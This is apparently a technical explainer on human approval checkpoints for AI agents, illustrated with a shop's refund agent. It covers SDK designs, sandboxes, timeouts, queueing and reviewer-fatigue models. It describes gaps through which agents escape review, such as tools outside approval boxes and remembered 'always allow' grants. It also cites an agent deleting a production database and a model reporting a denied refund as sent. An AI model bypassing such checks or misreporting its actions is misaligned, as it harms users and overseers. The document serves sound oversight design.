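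The table's position among other middleware also matters. In LangChain's newer mode, which pauses for each call separately, the approval middleware should come before any middleware that retries failed tools. Otherwise, LangChain warns, a retry prompts the supervisor again about a refund she has already approved.

### A tool for asking a person

The model can also decide when to ask. The developer gives it a tool whose only purpose is to put a question to someone:

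```
@tool
def ask_supervisor(question: str) -> str:
    """Ask the refund supervisor when the policy is unclear."""
    return ""     # never runs

interrupt_on = {"ask_supervisor": {"allowed_decisions": ["respond"]}}
```

When the model calls `ask_supervisor`, the middleware pauses and returns the supervisor's typed reply as the tool's output. This suits cases that no rule covers. For example, a customer might report two broken cups on an order that contained only one, and the model should call `ask_supervisor` even if the refund is only $12.

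A checkpoint that the model must trigger itself has the same weakness as an instruction in the prompt, because a model that has misinterpreted the task may not trigger it. According to Wang and colleagues, Microsoft's Agent Framework supports a related design in which the agent escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold. This design can miss errors that the model makes with high confidence.

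The supervisor's reply also isn't attached to any action. If she answers "yes" to "May I refund $480?", the model still has to call `issue_refund` separately. That call could contain $840, so the refund tool needs its own checkpoint.

### An approval box in a visual builder

People who don't program can build agents by joining boxes on a screen. An approval then becomes one more box:

```
customer message → agent → wait for supervisor → issue refund
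```

When a checkpoint is a box in a workflow diagram, the person who draws the diagram decides where the run stops, and anyone in the company can check it at a glance. But the checkpoint only blocks the path it sits on. If the agent's box has its own refund tool, the agent can pay the customer before the run reaches the supervisor, and the diagram looks the same with or without that tool.

An approval switch on the tool avoids this. In a September roadmap entry, Microsoft (2026) describes one for Copilot Studio, its visual agent builder, and lists it as still in development. Whoever builds the agent turns on approval for a tool, and the agent's calls to that tool then pause while a request appears in the chat where people use the agent, such as Microsoft Teams. The switch covers one tool in one agent, so a shop that gives the refund tool to a second agent has to turn on approval again there.

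### A pause at the edge of a sandbox

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files a program can change and which network addresses it can reach. Some coding agents run commands inside one without asking and pause only when a command needs to go outside:

```
def run_command(command):
    try:
        return run_inside(command, write=["/project"], network=[])
    except Blocked as reason:
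        if ask_person(command, reason) == "approve":
            return run_outside(command)
        return "The user refused."
```

In this design, the agent asks for approval when the operating system blocks an action, so the developer doesn't have to list dangerous commands in advance. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and Claude Code with its sandbox switched on all work this way. They also note that Anthropic, which develops Claude Code, reported that sandboxing cut its permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't show whether users judged the remaining requests any better.

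The design fails when an agent can do harm without crossing the boundary. An agent that may write to `/project` can delete everything in `/project`. If the shop opened the network to its payment service, the sandbox would treat a $4 refund and a $4,000 refund alike. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute the incident to a sandbox configured too broadly, which gave the agent write access to production resources during a development task.

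In this sketch, a blocked command may also have done part of its work before it reached the boundary. If the user approves, `run_outside` restarts it from the beginning, which is another form of the re-execution problem.

### What the reviewer can answer

Microsoft's tutorial gives the reviewer a yes or a no. LangChain's middleware has four answers, and they differ in what the model learns afterwards.

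If the supervisor approves, the tool runs and the model receives its ordinary output, with nothing to show that a person was involved.

An edit is harder to convey to the model. Suppose the reviewer cuts the refund from $480 to $240. The conversation still contains the model's request for $480, so the model might mistake the smaller refund for an error and request the other $240. LangChain therefore puts a note before the result to tell the model that a reviewer replaced the call and that it shouldn't repeat the original. Developers can change or remove the note. LangChain still advises small edits, because a large one may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool again.

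A rejection skips the tool and returns an error to the model, with the supervisor's reason if she gave one. A reason such as "The photo shows a different product" lets the model write a sensible reply to the customer; without one, the model has to guess why the call was rejected. The reason may also lead the model to try again with a different action. If the reason is "too much for a cash refund", for example, the model could try store credit next.

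`ask_supervisor` needs the fourth answer, a text reply, but allowing it on `issue_refund` is dangerous. The middleware skips the tool but presents the reply to the model as a successful result, so if the supervisor types "No, not this one", the model may tell the customer that the refund is on its way. LangChain warns against using replies to deny actions. The shortest way to require approval is to set a tool to `True` in the middleware's table, but this allows all four answers, so it's safer to list the permitted ones. LangChain's JavaScript edition also marks messages that the middleware wrote in place of a tool, so an application can show staff which messages didn't come from the tool itself.

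When the model requests several actions at once, the default mode matches answers to requests by position, as `interrupt()` does. The newer mode takes a separate answer for each request. However, if a reviewer's screen sends several answers together and one is invalid, the other tools can run while their requests still look unanswered. Answering those requests again runs the tools a second time.

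### How far an approval reaches

In OpenAI's SDK, an ordinary approval covers one tool call, identified by its call ID. If the model calls the refund tool again a minute later with the same arguments, the supervisor gets a new approval request.

A reviewer can use `alwaysApprove` to extend an approval to later calls to the same tool for the rest of the run. If she uses it on a $120 refund because she expects two or three more like it, the SDK would also let a $4,000 refund through without requiring approval. The SDK stores the decision with the run's saved state, so it still applies if the run pauses for something else and resumes later.

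An approval given through Copilot Studio's planned "approve for the session" button would also last beyond a single call, and OpenClaw's "allow always" is permanent. Button labels rarely make these differences clear, and a user trying to dismiss one prompt may not realise that she has answered all the later ones too.

A single approval can also cover several actions in advance. When an OpenAI agent operates a computer screen, the model may send a batch of actions, such as moving the pointer and then clicking, and the SDK can raise one approval request for the whole batch. The reviewer's screen has to list every action. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, asks users to approve a plan and later to review the finished code. A plan is easier to read than forty commands, but the user approves it before the agent has chosen the exact commands. For example, "Refund everyone affected by the warehouse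 flood" might be a reasonable plan, but it doesn't specify the refund amounts.

Remembered approvals tend to accumulate. In their main text, Wang and colleagues list only two systems, OpenClaw and Cursor's administrator policy, that let users narrow an agent's permissions again. In the appendix they add edits to Claude Code's settings, so the count depends on what qualifies, but they also observe there that users rarely narrow permissions they have already widened.

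### What 21 production systems do

The same survey gives the best available picture of which designs are common. Besides the 21 systems, it covered 59 papers and 26 security plug-ins. Only five of the papers and four of the plug-ins offer approval at runtime, compared with 15 of the systems, so companies have built far more of these checkpoints than researchers have studied. Wang and colleagues compared the designs along six dimensions:

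| Dimension | Common in production | Rare or absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | A single command or tool call | A whole plan; a bundle of related actions |
| How much one answer covers | One command | One plan |
| What triggers the request | Every action, a sandbox boundary, a dangerous pattern or the user's own rules | The agent's own low confidence |
| Possible answers | Yes or no, with an option to remember the choice | Editing the arguments |
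| How the system reduces prompts | "Always allow" | Estimating each action's risk |
| What the user sees | The raw command | A plan, or a summary that expands into detail |

Clicking "always allow" is the most common way to reduce prompts, but the researchers consider it the worst for long-term security because each click widens what the agent may do without asking. The less common kinds of request have the most informative displays. Claude Code shows a file edit as a comparison of the old and new text, but its default prompt for a shell command shows only the command. Manus, a general-purpose agent, and ChatGPT's Actions feature may show little more than a request to allow the action.

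The researchers prefer a system that estimates risk and asks for approval only when an action is dangerous. They cite a research prototype, RTBAS, that prevented every targeted attack in controlled experiments and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. They write that no production system has adopted this approach, but their appendix describes Cursor as asking when estimated risk is high and Codex as approximating the approach through its sandbox. It would therefore be safer to describe the approach as rare in production than as absent.

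The survey counts products and features without weighting them by number of users. The researchers worked from public documentation, which may omit internal mechanisms. Two of them independently coded a random 20% of the papers and systems, and one coded the rest with spot checks from the other. LangChain is listed among the production systems although it is a toolkit, so its entry for editing arguments records what developers can build with it. These limits don't undermine the broad finding that single-command prompts dominate, but small differences between categories deserve little weight.

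### Choosing where to put it

| Place | Example | What decides that the run stops | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a step | LangGraph's `interrupt()` | A condition in the step's code | A new tool whose author forgot the pause |
| Before a named step | LangGraph's breakpoints | The run reaching that step | The same action in another step |
| On the tool | OpenAI's Agents SDK | A fixed setting or the call's arguments | Several small calls; another tool with the same effect |
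| In a central table | LangChain's middleware, Strands Agents | A rule for the tool's name and arguments | In LangChain, a tool missing from the table |
| In a tool for asking | LangChain's `respond` answer | The model | Anything the model doesn't think to ask about |
| In a visual builder | A box on a diagram | The person who draws the diagram | A tool inside the agent's own box |
| At a sandbox boundary | Codex | The operating system's limits | Harm inside the boundary |

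The main trade-off is between context and coverage. A pause inside a step can show the supervisor whatever the program has found out by then, including the customer's six earlier refunds. A central rule usually has access to only the tool's name and arguments, but it is harder to forget because the developer can write it once to cover tools added later.

LangChain's table narrows the gap because each entry accepts a function that writes the description the reviewer sees, and that function can look up the order. Someone still has to write the function for each tool and could easily forget, but forgetting does less damage when review is the default. The first call to an unlisted `issue_store_credit` stops, and the supervisor sees only the tool's name and an amount, so she may have to look up the customer herself before she answers. If the shop relied on each tool's author to add a pause, and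 the author forgot, she wouldn't hear about the credit at all.

For large refunds, it makes sense to use both the table and a check inside the refund tool. The table specifies that a person must be asked, and the tool checks that someone approved this order and this amount. The check inside the tool also covers calls that bypass the table, such as those from a nightly script that imports the same function.

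## What happens when nobody answers

Suppose the agent requests the $480 refund at 18:00 on Friday, and the only supervisor is away until 09:00 on Monday. The request waits 63 hours. LangGraph has no deadline of its own, so if the supervisor never answered, the request would wait indefinitely. The customer hears nothing in the meantime, and other work may stop too, depending on which resources the program was holding when it paused.

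### What a waiting run holds up

A program can lock a record so that nobody else can change it while the program works. If the refund code locks the order before it asks for approval, a colleague who tries to correct the customer's address on Saturday can't save the change. An open database transaction, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, can also keep records locked and tie up one of the database's limited connections until it ends. The program should finish its transaction before the pause and start a new one after the answer.

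CloudBees' *How can I approve a deployment and add an optional delay* includes a sample for Jenkins, an open-source server that tests and releases software automatically. The sample asks for approval first and takes the release lock only after someone has answered, so a forgotten request doesn't block anyone else's release.

Credentials can expire during the wait. If the agent gets a one-hour access token for the payment service on Friday evening, the refund fails on Monday even though the supervisor approved it. *Step functions task token expires after 6.5h*, a user's post on an AWS forum, describes a similar failure in a workflow that was waiting for a machine rather than a person. The task had an eight-hour limit, but after 6 hours and 35 minutes AWS rejected the regular signals a script was sending to keep it alive, because a security token had expired. The program should fetch its credentials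 after the approval. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, a job can read a protected environment's passwords and keys only after a reviewer approves the job.

Parallel branches wait for each other. The shop's agent might request the refund in one branch and book a courier to collect the broken goods in another. The booking takes seconds, but if the email to the customer needs both results, it can't go out until Monday. A deadline can make this worse. In AWS Step Functions, a missed deadline is an error, and an uncaught error in one branch can abort tasks in the others. AWS only promises to try to cancel jobs that those tasks have already started, so the courier may still come.

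An unanswered request can also block unrelated jobs. Jenkins runs jobs in a limited number of slots, called executors. *Pipeline input step should never use an executor*, a 2019 entry in Jenkins' issue tracker, reports that a job keeps its executor if it pauses inside a block that reserved one. On a server with four executors, four such unanswered requests would leave none for other jobs. Developers can put the pause outside the block, as the CloudBees sample does, but Jenkins' *Jobs waiting on input, grab an executor after restart* reports that in 2017 even jobs written this way took up executors after the server restarted.

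Abandoned requests pile up even if each one uses almost no resources. Martin (2015), in *Workflow manual input step*, asked other Jenkins users how the pause was supposed to work. One of them, James Nord, explained how to free the executors, then pointed out the next problem of more than 1,000 builds still waiting for an answer. He suggested a timeout that aborts a build if nobody wants it. Step Functions can hold many more waiting requests, but AWS's *Troubleshooting issues in Step Functions* gives a limit of 1,000,000 open executions per account in each region, after which new ones fail. Since each can wait for a year, a company that abandoned 3,000 requests a day would reach the limit in about 11 months.

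### What the software does by default

Some systems wait until someone answers. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, the library behind Claude Code, the developer can supply a callback function that the SDK calls whenever a tool needs approval. According to Anthropic, it "can stay pending indefinitely". If the answer may take longer than the process can stay running, the developer can return a `defer` decision, which lets the process exit and resume later. AWS's *Best practices for Step Functions* warns that workflows have no timeout unless the developer sets one, and can get stuck waiting for a response that never comes.

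Other systems eventually time out. An older edition of GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, written for companies that host GitHub themselves, gives a limit of 30 days. Elastic, which makes search and monitoring software, gives people 72 hours to respond to a paused workflow. Jenkins lets developers set their own limit by wrapping the pause in a separate timeout. Jenkins' *Allow input timeout parameter*, from 2019, reports that this doesn't work when the pause is part of a stage's declaration.

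When an agent runs in a scheduled job or on a build server, there may be nobody to ask. Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* describes an agent SDK with no built-in prompt, so a request that needs permission fails unless the developer has supplied a callback.

| System | Default when no answer comes | How a developer can change it |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Waits indefinitely | Run a separate timer that resumes the graph with a refusal |
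| Anthropic's Agent SDK, with a callback | Waits indefinitely | Refuse after a deadline inside the callback |
| AWS Step Functions | Waits up to a year | Set `TimeoutSeconds` or `HeartbeatSeconds` |
| GitHub Actions | Job fails after 30 days | Cancel the job earlier |
| Elastic | Step fails after 72 hours | Set `timeout` |
| Jenkins | No limit on the pause itself | Wrap the pause in a timeout |
| Snowflake's SDK, without a callback | Request fails | Supply a callback |
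| Claude Code in a script, with nothing set up to answer | Refuses the call and continues | Add rules that allow specific calls |

None of these defaults approves the action, but Claude Code's behaviour has changed between versions. Since version 2.1.302, a script that runs it with the `-p` option starts it in manual mode unless the developer chooses another mode. Claude Code then refuses calls that need approval unless a rule or a program approves them. Anthropic notes that some earlier runs could start in auto mode, in which a second model, rather than a person, reviews actions. An overnight job that used to finish might therefore have calls refused after an upgrade, and it might previously have run without the human review its owner expected.

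A script can also hang when the developer has set up a callback, because Claude Code waits for the callback, which may be waiting for someone who is away. Anthropic's `--permission-prompts none` setting prevents this by refusing any action that would have needed an answer, telling the model that nobody can approve it, and letting the run continue. The final result lists the refusals. The owner of a nightly job should check that list, since a run can finish without having done an essential step.

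If a build server kills a Claude Code run while the run is waiting for permission, the request stays unanswered, and the run continues its unfinished turn when someone resumes it. This is better than treating the shutdown as an answer, but the action may still be pending long after the server has reported the job as terminated.

### How long a queue gets

Even a supervisor who is at her desk can only answer so many requests. Suppose requests arrive at random, *a* of them an hour on average, and she can answer *m* an hour, with some taking longer than others. If *a* is smaller than *m*, the standard model of a single queue gives the mean time from request to answer as:

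*W* = 1 / (*m* − *a*) hours

The formula is easy to derive. If *a* requests arrive each hour and each stays for *W* hours, then on average *aW* requests are pending at any moment. A new request must wait for all of those and then for its own answer, and each takes 1/*m* hours. So *W* = (*aW* + 1)/*m*, which rearranges to the formula above. (The model assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, under which the request she is already working on also needs another 1/*m* hours on average.)

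The following figures are illustrative. A supervisor who takes 40 seconds per request can answer 90 an hour:

| Requests an hour | Mean time to an answer | Mean number pending |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 minutes | 2 |
| 85 | 12 minutes | 17 |
| 95 | No stable average | Grows by about 5 an hour |

Going from 60 requests an hour to 85 adds about 40% to the reviewer's work and makes customers wait six times as long. At 95, she never catches up. Real queues will differ from the model. If every request took exactly 40 seconds, the mean wait at 85 an hour would be just over 6 minutes instead of 12. If requests came in bursts, as they might when an agent works through a whole mailbox, the mean wait would be longer.

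The model also assumes that she is there. If five requests an hour arrive between Friday evening and Monday morning, she comes back to 315 of them. Clearing them would take three and a half hours if she had nothing else to do. If new requests arrive on Monday at 60 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 30 an hour and would take ten and a half hours to clear. The next section models how her judgement holds up under this load.

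McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) attributes 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking to human oversight and 20 to 25% to the language model's usage fees. For agents that sign up new bank customers, McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of runs. If each review took ten minutes, one expert reviewing nonstop could keep up with 60 runs an hour at the 10% rate and 30 at the 20% rate.

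McKinsey's figures are estimates based on its own analysis and experience with clients, and the article doesn't explain how it measured them. They cover oversight in general, which may include reviews that don't pause the agent. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times column by an executive at the database company MongoDB, repeats the cost figures and calls for evidence on where human review catches real problems and where it only adds delay. Neither article reports how long requests wait. The 30-day and 72-hour limits in product documentation only show how long a request may wait before it times out.

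### What to do at the deadline

The shop's original refund code refuses a request if nobody answers within 24 hours. The Friday request times out at 18:00 on Saturday, 39 hours before the supervisor returns. The code then sends the model the message "The supervisor refused", although she never saw the request, and the model may well repeat this to the customer. A timeout needs its own message, such as "Nobody has reviewed this refund yet. No money was sent."

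If the message is truthful and the deadline is counted in working hours, refusing is usually the right default for refunds. The customer is annoyed and may dispute the charge with her bank, but the shop can still pay her later. But refusing is safe only when doing nothing is safe. Suppose the agent notices that a refund went to the wrong card and asks permission to cancel it before the bank's midnight cut-off. If nobody answers and the program refuses, the shop loses the money.

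Approving requests on timeout removes the delay, but also most of the protection. A $4,000 refund would go out because it was requested on a Friday evening. Anyone who learned the rule could submit claims when the supervisor was away, or submit more than the supervisor could review before the deadline. The shop might accept that risk for a $12 refund, but then it would do better to exempt small refunds from the checkpoint and check them afterwards. Otherwise, someone reading its records could think a supervisor had reviewed refunds that were approved automatically.

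Escalating passes the request to someone else. In LangGraph, the shop would have to write this itself, for example as a job that runs every 15 minutes:

```
for request in pending_requests():
    if request.working_hours_waiting > 8:
        close(request)
        graph.invoke(Command(resume={"approved": False,
                                     "reason": "no answer"}),
                     request.config)
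    elif request.working_hours_waiting > 4:
        notify_once("duty manager", request)
```

The duty manager may know less about refunds than the supervisor, and she may be away too, so escalation still needs a final default. Here, the code refuses the request after eight working hours. Both people might also answer, or one might click "approve" just as the deadline passes. The application should accept whichever answer arrives first and close the request in the same database operation, so that a second answer has no effect.

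Cancelling and undoing suits a run that has already changed something. By Friday evening the agent may have booked the courier and marked the broken item as returned. If the refund isn't going ahead, the program should cancel the booking and correct the stock record. Cui (2024) explains in *How to handle execution timeouts in AWS Step Functions* that a workflow can catch the error from a step that times out and run repairs automatically. This only works if the deadline is on the approval step. If the whole workflow times out, it can't run the repairs itself, so something outside it has to detect the timeout.

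The agent can cancel a courier who hasn't left yet, but some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that promised the customer her money. Undoing can also fail halfway. If the program cancels the courier but crashes before it corrects the stock record, the shop's data has a new error. *Waiting for the order*, a programming exercise about a coffee shop, ends the workflow if the customer or the barista doesn't respond in time. A real coffee shop would still have to tell a customer who had already ordered that no coffee was coming.

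### Shortening the wait

An approval request's expiry date should suit the schedules of the people who have to answer. The example in AWS's documentation sets a heartbeat of 600 seconds, so the waiting task fails if it receives no response within ten minutes. If a developer copies this setting into an approval and nothing sends heartbeats, requests will fail whenever a supervisor is away for longer than that, such as at lunch. Heartbeats are useful if the approval website sends them while a request is in the supervisor's queue. A missing heartbeat then means that the website has failed, while a missed longer deadline means that the supervisor hasn't answered, and these problems need different fixes.

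Reminders work only if they reach somebody. Anthropic's SDK can trigger a Slack message, an email or a phone notification when Claude is waiting for approval, and Elastic can send links that let people respond without signing in. These links save time, but the shop should check whether someone who receives a forwarded copy could use it too. Requests can also disappear from view when an application restarts. Letta, a platform for building agents, lets a new session list pending approvals and show them again.

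A substitute helps more than a reminder when the supervisor is overloaded. In the queue model, one person who can answer 90 requests an hour falls behind when 95 arrive. If a second person who works at the same speed shares the queue, the mean time to an answer drops to just under a minute. The substitute needs the same authority and information as the supervisor, and someone has to arrange weekend and holiday cover in advance.

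Grouping requests reduces the number of interruptions. If a warehouse flood damages 40 orders, the supervisor can read about the flood once and then go through a list of 40 refunds. She should be able to refuse individual refunds, or one doubtful claim will either delay the other 39 or be approved with them. Grouping also makes the first requests wait for the rest to arrive. A daily list at 16:00 would be fine for refunds but useless for the wrong-card case.

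The agent can often continue work that doesn't depend on the answer. While the $480 refund awaits approval, the agent can reply to other customers and book this customer's courier. The developer has to decide which tasks are independent. A message saying "your refund is on its way" depends on the approval even if the code treats it as a separate task.

Sometimes the run doesn't need to wait. The agent can prepare the refund, save it as a draft in the payment system and finish. On Monday the supervisor opens the draft and releases the money. Pearson and colleagues consider an ordinary queue or ticket system simpler than a LangGraph pause if people handle approval outside the workflow and the process never resumes inside it. The CloudBees sample instead lets the approver delay a release by up to 24 hours, so someone can approve it in the afternoon and have it go out at night, when nobody is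 there to answer a prompt.

Finally, the developer can move the checkpoint later. An agent that asks before it looks up the order, again before it calculates the amount and again before it pays can get stuck three times. The first two steps do no harm, so it can do them on Friday evening without asking and pause once, just before the payment. On Monday the supervisor sees the finished calculation, and one approval completes the refund. If a run contains several steps that nobody can undo, such as a payment and an email confirming it, the developer should put them together at the end and place the checkpoint before the first of them. If the supervisor refuses, the work done before the checkpoint is wasted, but for a refund that is only an order lookup and a little arithmetic.

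## Models of how often an agent should ask

Moving a checkpoint later cuts the number of pauses in a run. The shop also has to decide which refunds are worth a pause. Its $100 limit has so far been a guess, but it can replace the guess with a short calculation if it can estimate four numbers.

### Expected loss against the cost of asking

Let *p* be the chance that a refund is wrong, *L* the shop's loss if it pays a wrong one, *d* the chance that the supervisor catches the mistake, and *c* the cost of asking her. The shop should ask when:

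*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

The product *p* × *L* is the expected loss if nobody reviews the refund. Multiplying by *d* gives the part of that loss a review would prevent.

Suppose 5% of requests like the $480 refund are wrong, and the shop loses the whole amount each time. The expected loss is then $24 per request. The shop could take *d* from Yan's experiment, where participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions shown to them in prompts, so they caught about 60%. At that rate, a review prevents $14.40 of loss on average. If asking costs $3, including the supervisor's minute, the interruption and the customer's wait, the shop should ask.

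With the same inputs, a review prevents as much loss as it costs when the refund is $100, which is also the limit in the shop's code. Reviewing a $30 refund would cost $3 and prevent a loss of 90 cents. If only 1% of requests were wrong, reviewing the $480 refund would prevent a loss of $2.88, so the shop should issue it without review. The same is true if the supervisor catches only one mistake in ten, because her review then prevents a loss of only $2.40. In that case the refund is still as risky as before, so the shop would need some other protection, such as a cap on the refund tool.

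*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves a version of this rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Here, review is worthwhile only if the chance that the software is right is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the chance that an error remains after review. In the refund example, the agent is wrong 5% of the time and the supervisor misses 40% of those errors, so *r* is 2%. The threshold is 97.4%, and the agent is right only 95% of the time, so it should again ask.

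The supervisor can also refuse a refund that the customer deserves. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, describe the basic comparison as standard and include both kinds of reviewer error in it. If she refuses 5% of valid refunds, and each such refusal costs the shop $60 in lost business, the expected cost per request rises by $2.85 and the break-even refund rises from $100 to $195.

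Yu and colleagues show that if the shop can review only a limited number of cases, it should pick those with the largest expected saving, so each further review is worth less than the one before. They also show that reviewing a set of cases raises the share of correct decisions only if the reviewer is more accurate on those cases than the agent. A supervisor who is right 94% of the time would make slightly more mistakes than an agent that is right 95% of the time, though she could still save money if her mistakes cost less than the agent's.

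A small *p* is hard to estimate. Under the rule, the agent should ask about a $4,000 refund whenever the chance of an error is above 0.125%. Lonkar gives a rule of thumb that after *n* independent cases without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The shop would have to check about 2,400 large refunds and find no errors before it could justify skipping the supervisor.

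Yu and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested their rule on predictions of whether a river would become too warm for salmon. They counted a missed warning as heavily as 100 reviews, so the rule had to detect risks of around 1%. A risk estimator built from six kinds of signal ranked the predictor's errors slightly better than the predictor's own confidence did. Yet it sent 44% of days to review, against 31% for a simple confidence rule, and its total penalty was about a third higher. A shop with a plain dollar limit may not gain much from a more elaborate risk score.

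The burden of asking also varies. *Queue & AI* (2026) measures the burden of using a reviewer's time by the extra waiting this causes for other work. In the earlier queue example, one more request adds about 6 minutes to customers' combined waiting time when the supervisor gets 60 requests an hour, and 3.6 hours when she gets 85.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model in which the best share of actions to review depends on the expected harm from an unreviewed action. The best share is about a fifth when that harm is a third of the cost of a review, and rises to all actions when the harm exceeds that cost. The formula has no term for the reviewer's mistakes, so it assumes that reviews stay equally effective no matter how many the reviewer does in a day.

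### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance that she stops a dangerous action, depends on how many requests she has already had:

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of requests so far and *C* is her capacity. She catches everything for the first *C* requests. Each further request lowers her reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, her reliability is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

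This changes the expected-loss rule, because a request now also lowers *d* for the requests that follow it. Suppose the supervisor has answered 25 requests and still has twenty $480 refunds ahead of her when a $120 refund arrives. Reviewing it costs $3 and would prevent an expected loss of $5.88, a net saving of $2.88. But the review also moves each of the twenty later refunds one place down the curve, which lowers *d* by two percentage points. Each of those refunds has an expected loss of $24, so the drop adds 48 cents per refund, or $9.60 in total. This is more than the review saves, so the shop would do better to pay the $120 without asking.

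Turan simulated the effect on 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server, and deliberately chose many hard cases. The labels put 42 actions down as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and the simulation counts the last two groups, 83 in all, as dangerous. A guard program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions below a threshold run at once, and the others go to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action gets through if the guard lets it run or if the reviewer misses it. Turan varied the threshold to find the share of requests at which the fewest got through:

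| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A hand calculation gives 52%, close to the simulated 57%. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through all 125 requests, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss none of those in the first 25 requests, about 41% of those in the next 40 and 80% of those in the last 60. The simulated figure is higher, probably because more of the dangerous actions came late in the list.

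The result depends heavily on the assumed curve, whose slope, floor and capacity nobody fitted to real people. Turan describes the result as a consequence of the model. Raising the floor from 20% to 70% reduces the share missed in the hand calculation from 52% to 22%, which leaves much less to gain from sending fewer requests. In the model, five reviewers who took 25 requests each would miss nothing, because all of them would stay within capacity. The model also leaves out recovery during breaks and assumes that fresh reviewers make no mistakes, although Turan notes that real ones do.

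The percentages are less reliable than they look because one person, Turan, decided which actions were dangerous. To see how far others might disagree, Turan had a language model label the same actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. The three sets of labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. The model labeled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious role. The majority label matched Turan's 74% of the time. These results suggest that reasonable people might disagree about many of the actions, but they don't measure how much human reviewers would disagree, because a model played all three roles.

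Turan credits this way of modelling fatigue to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which assumes a different decline. In its simulations, a person's accuracy at sorting images first rises with practice and then falls along an S-shaped curve. The paper's three example curves level off at accuracies between 50% and 70%. The general shape is based on psychological research, but the reviewers are simulated here too.

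Evidence from people at work is mixed. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women. They found no drop in the share of cancers detected as the experts worked through 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The time spent on each case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Most of the recalls the experts stopped making were false alarms.

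If approvals followed the same pattern as mammogram readings, a supervisor could speed up and refuse less without missing more bad refunds. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people who review agents' code tend to approve more over time, but that doesn't necessarily mean they miss more problems. The comparison is limited because the mammogram readers were trained specialists who set their own pace and took breaks when they chose, and because a missed cancer is far more serious than a bad refund.

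Nurses' responses to software alerts suggest the opposite. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of UK hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them and reported feeling less vigilant than nurses who got fewer than 10. The UK study compared different nurses at one time and relied partly on self-reports, so it can't establish that the alerts caused the difference.

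### When to check during a long task

The refund needs one decision, but an agent may take a dozen steps before it produces anything a person can judge. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) ask at which of those steps the agent should stop for the user to check its work, so that the task is finished correctly in the least time.

In an initial study, eight people each supervised existing agents on five tasks. When the result looked wrong, participants usually checked each step from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One participant said that checking every step would be worse than doing the task alone.

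Zhou and colleagues turned this routine into a model with five inputs:

- the chance that the agent gets each step right
- the time the user needs to confirm that the work so far is correct
- the time to inspect one earlier step when looking for an error
- the time to explain the correction
- the time the agent takes to redo a step

The chances and times can differ from step to step. Once the agent makes a mistake, the model treats every later step as wrong until someone corrects it. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish is then:

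```
time to confirm at j
+ P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × best time from j to the end
+ the sum, over each step m from i+1 to j, of
    P(first error is at m) ×
      ( time to inspect steps i+1 to m
      + time to explain the correction
      + time to redo steps m to j
      + best time from m−1 to the end )
```

The "best time" in each line depends on making the best choice of the following check, so the program uses dynamic programming. It starts at the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards, storing the best next check for every possible starting point. If the user finds an error at step 6, the program looks up the best next check after step 5. If the agent changes its plan, the program recalculates the schedule. The time to explain a correction doesn't affect the schedule, because someone has to correct each error wherever the checks are.

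If an agent has a 91% chance of success at each step of a 12-step image-editing task, it finishes without an error only 32% of the time. Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and redoing a step also takes 10. If the first step goes wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo all 12 steps, which takes two minutes. A check after step 4 would have limited this to 40 seconds. If the error comes at step 12, the agent redoes one step either way, and the check after step 4 wastes 10 seconds.

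In simulations of a 16-step version, the best schedule depended heavily on the agent's accuracy. When the agent was at most 70% accurate per step, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. At 99% accuracy, it had only the check at the end. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around them. The checks were farther apart when confirmation took longer, and closer together when redoing work took longer.

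Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. They simulated the agent so that they could control its speed and errors. Each participant supervised a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game, once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. The researchers took the confirmation and inspection times from a ten-person pilot and updated them during the study. The agent's accuracy and most of its step times came from their own earlier runs and published work.

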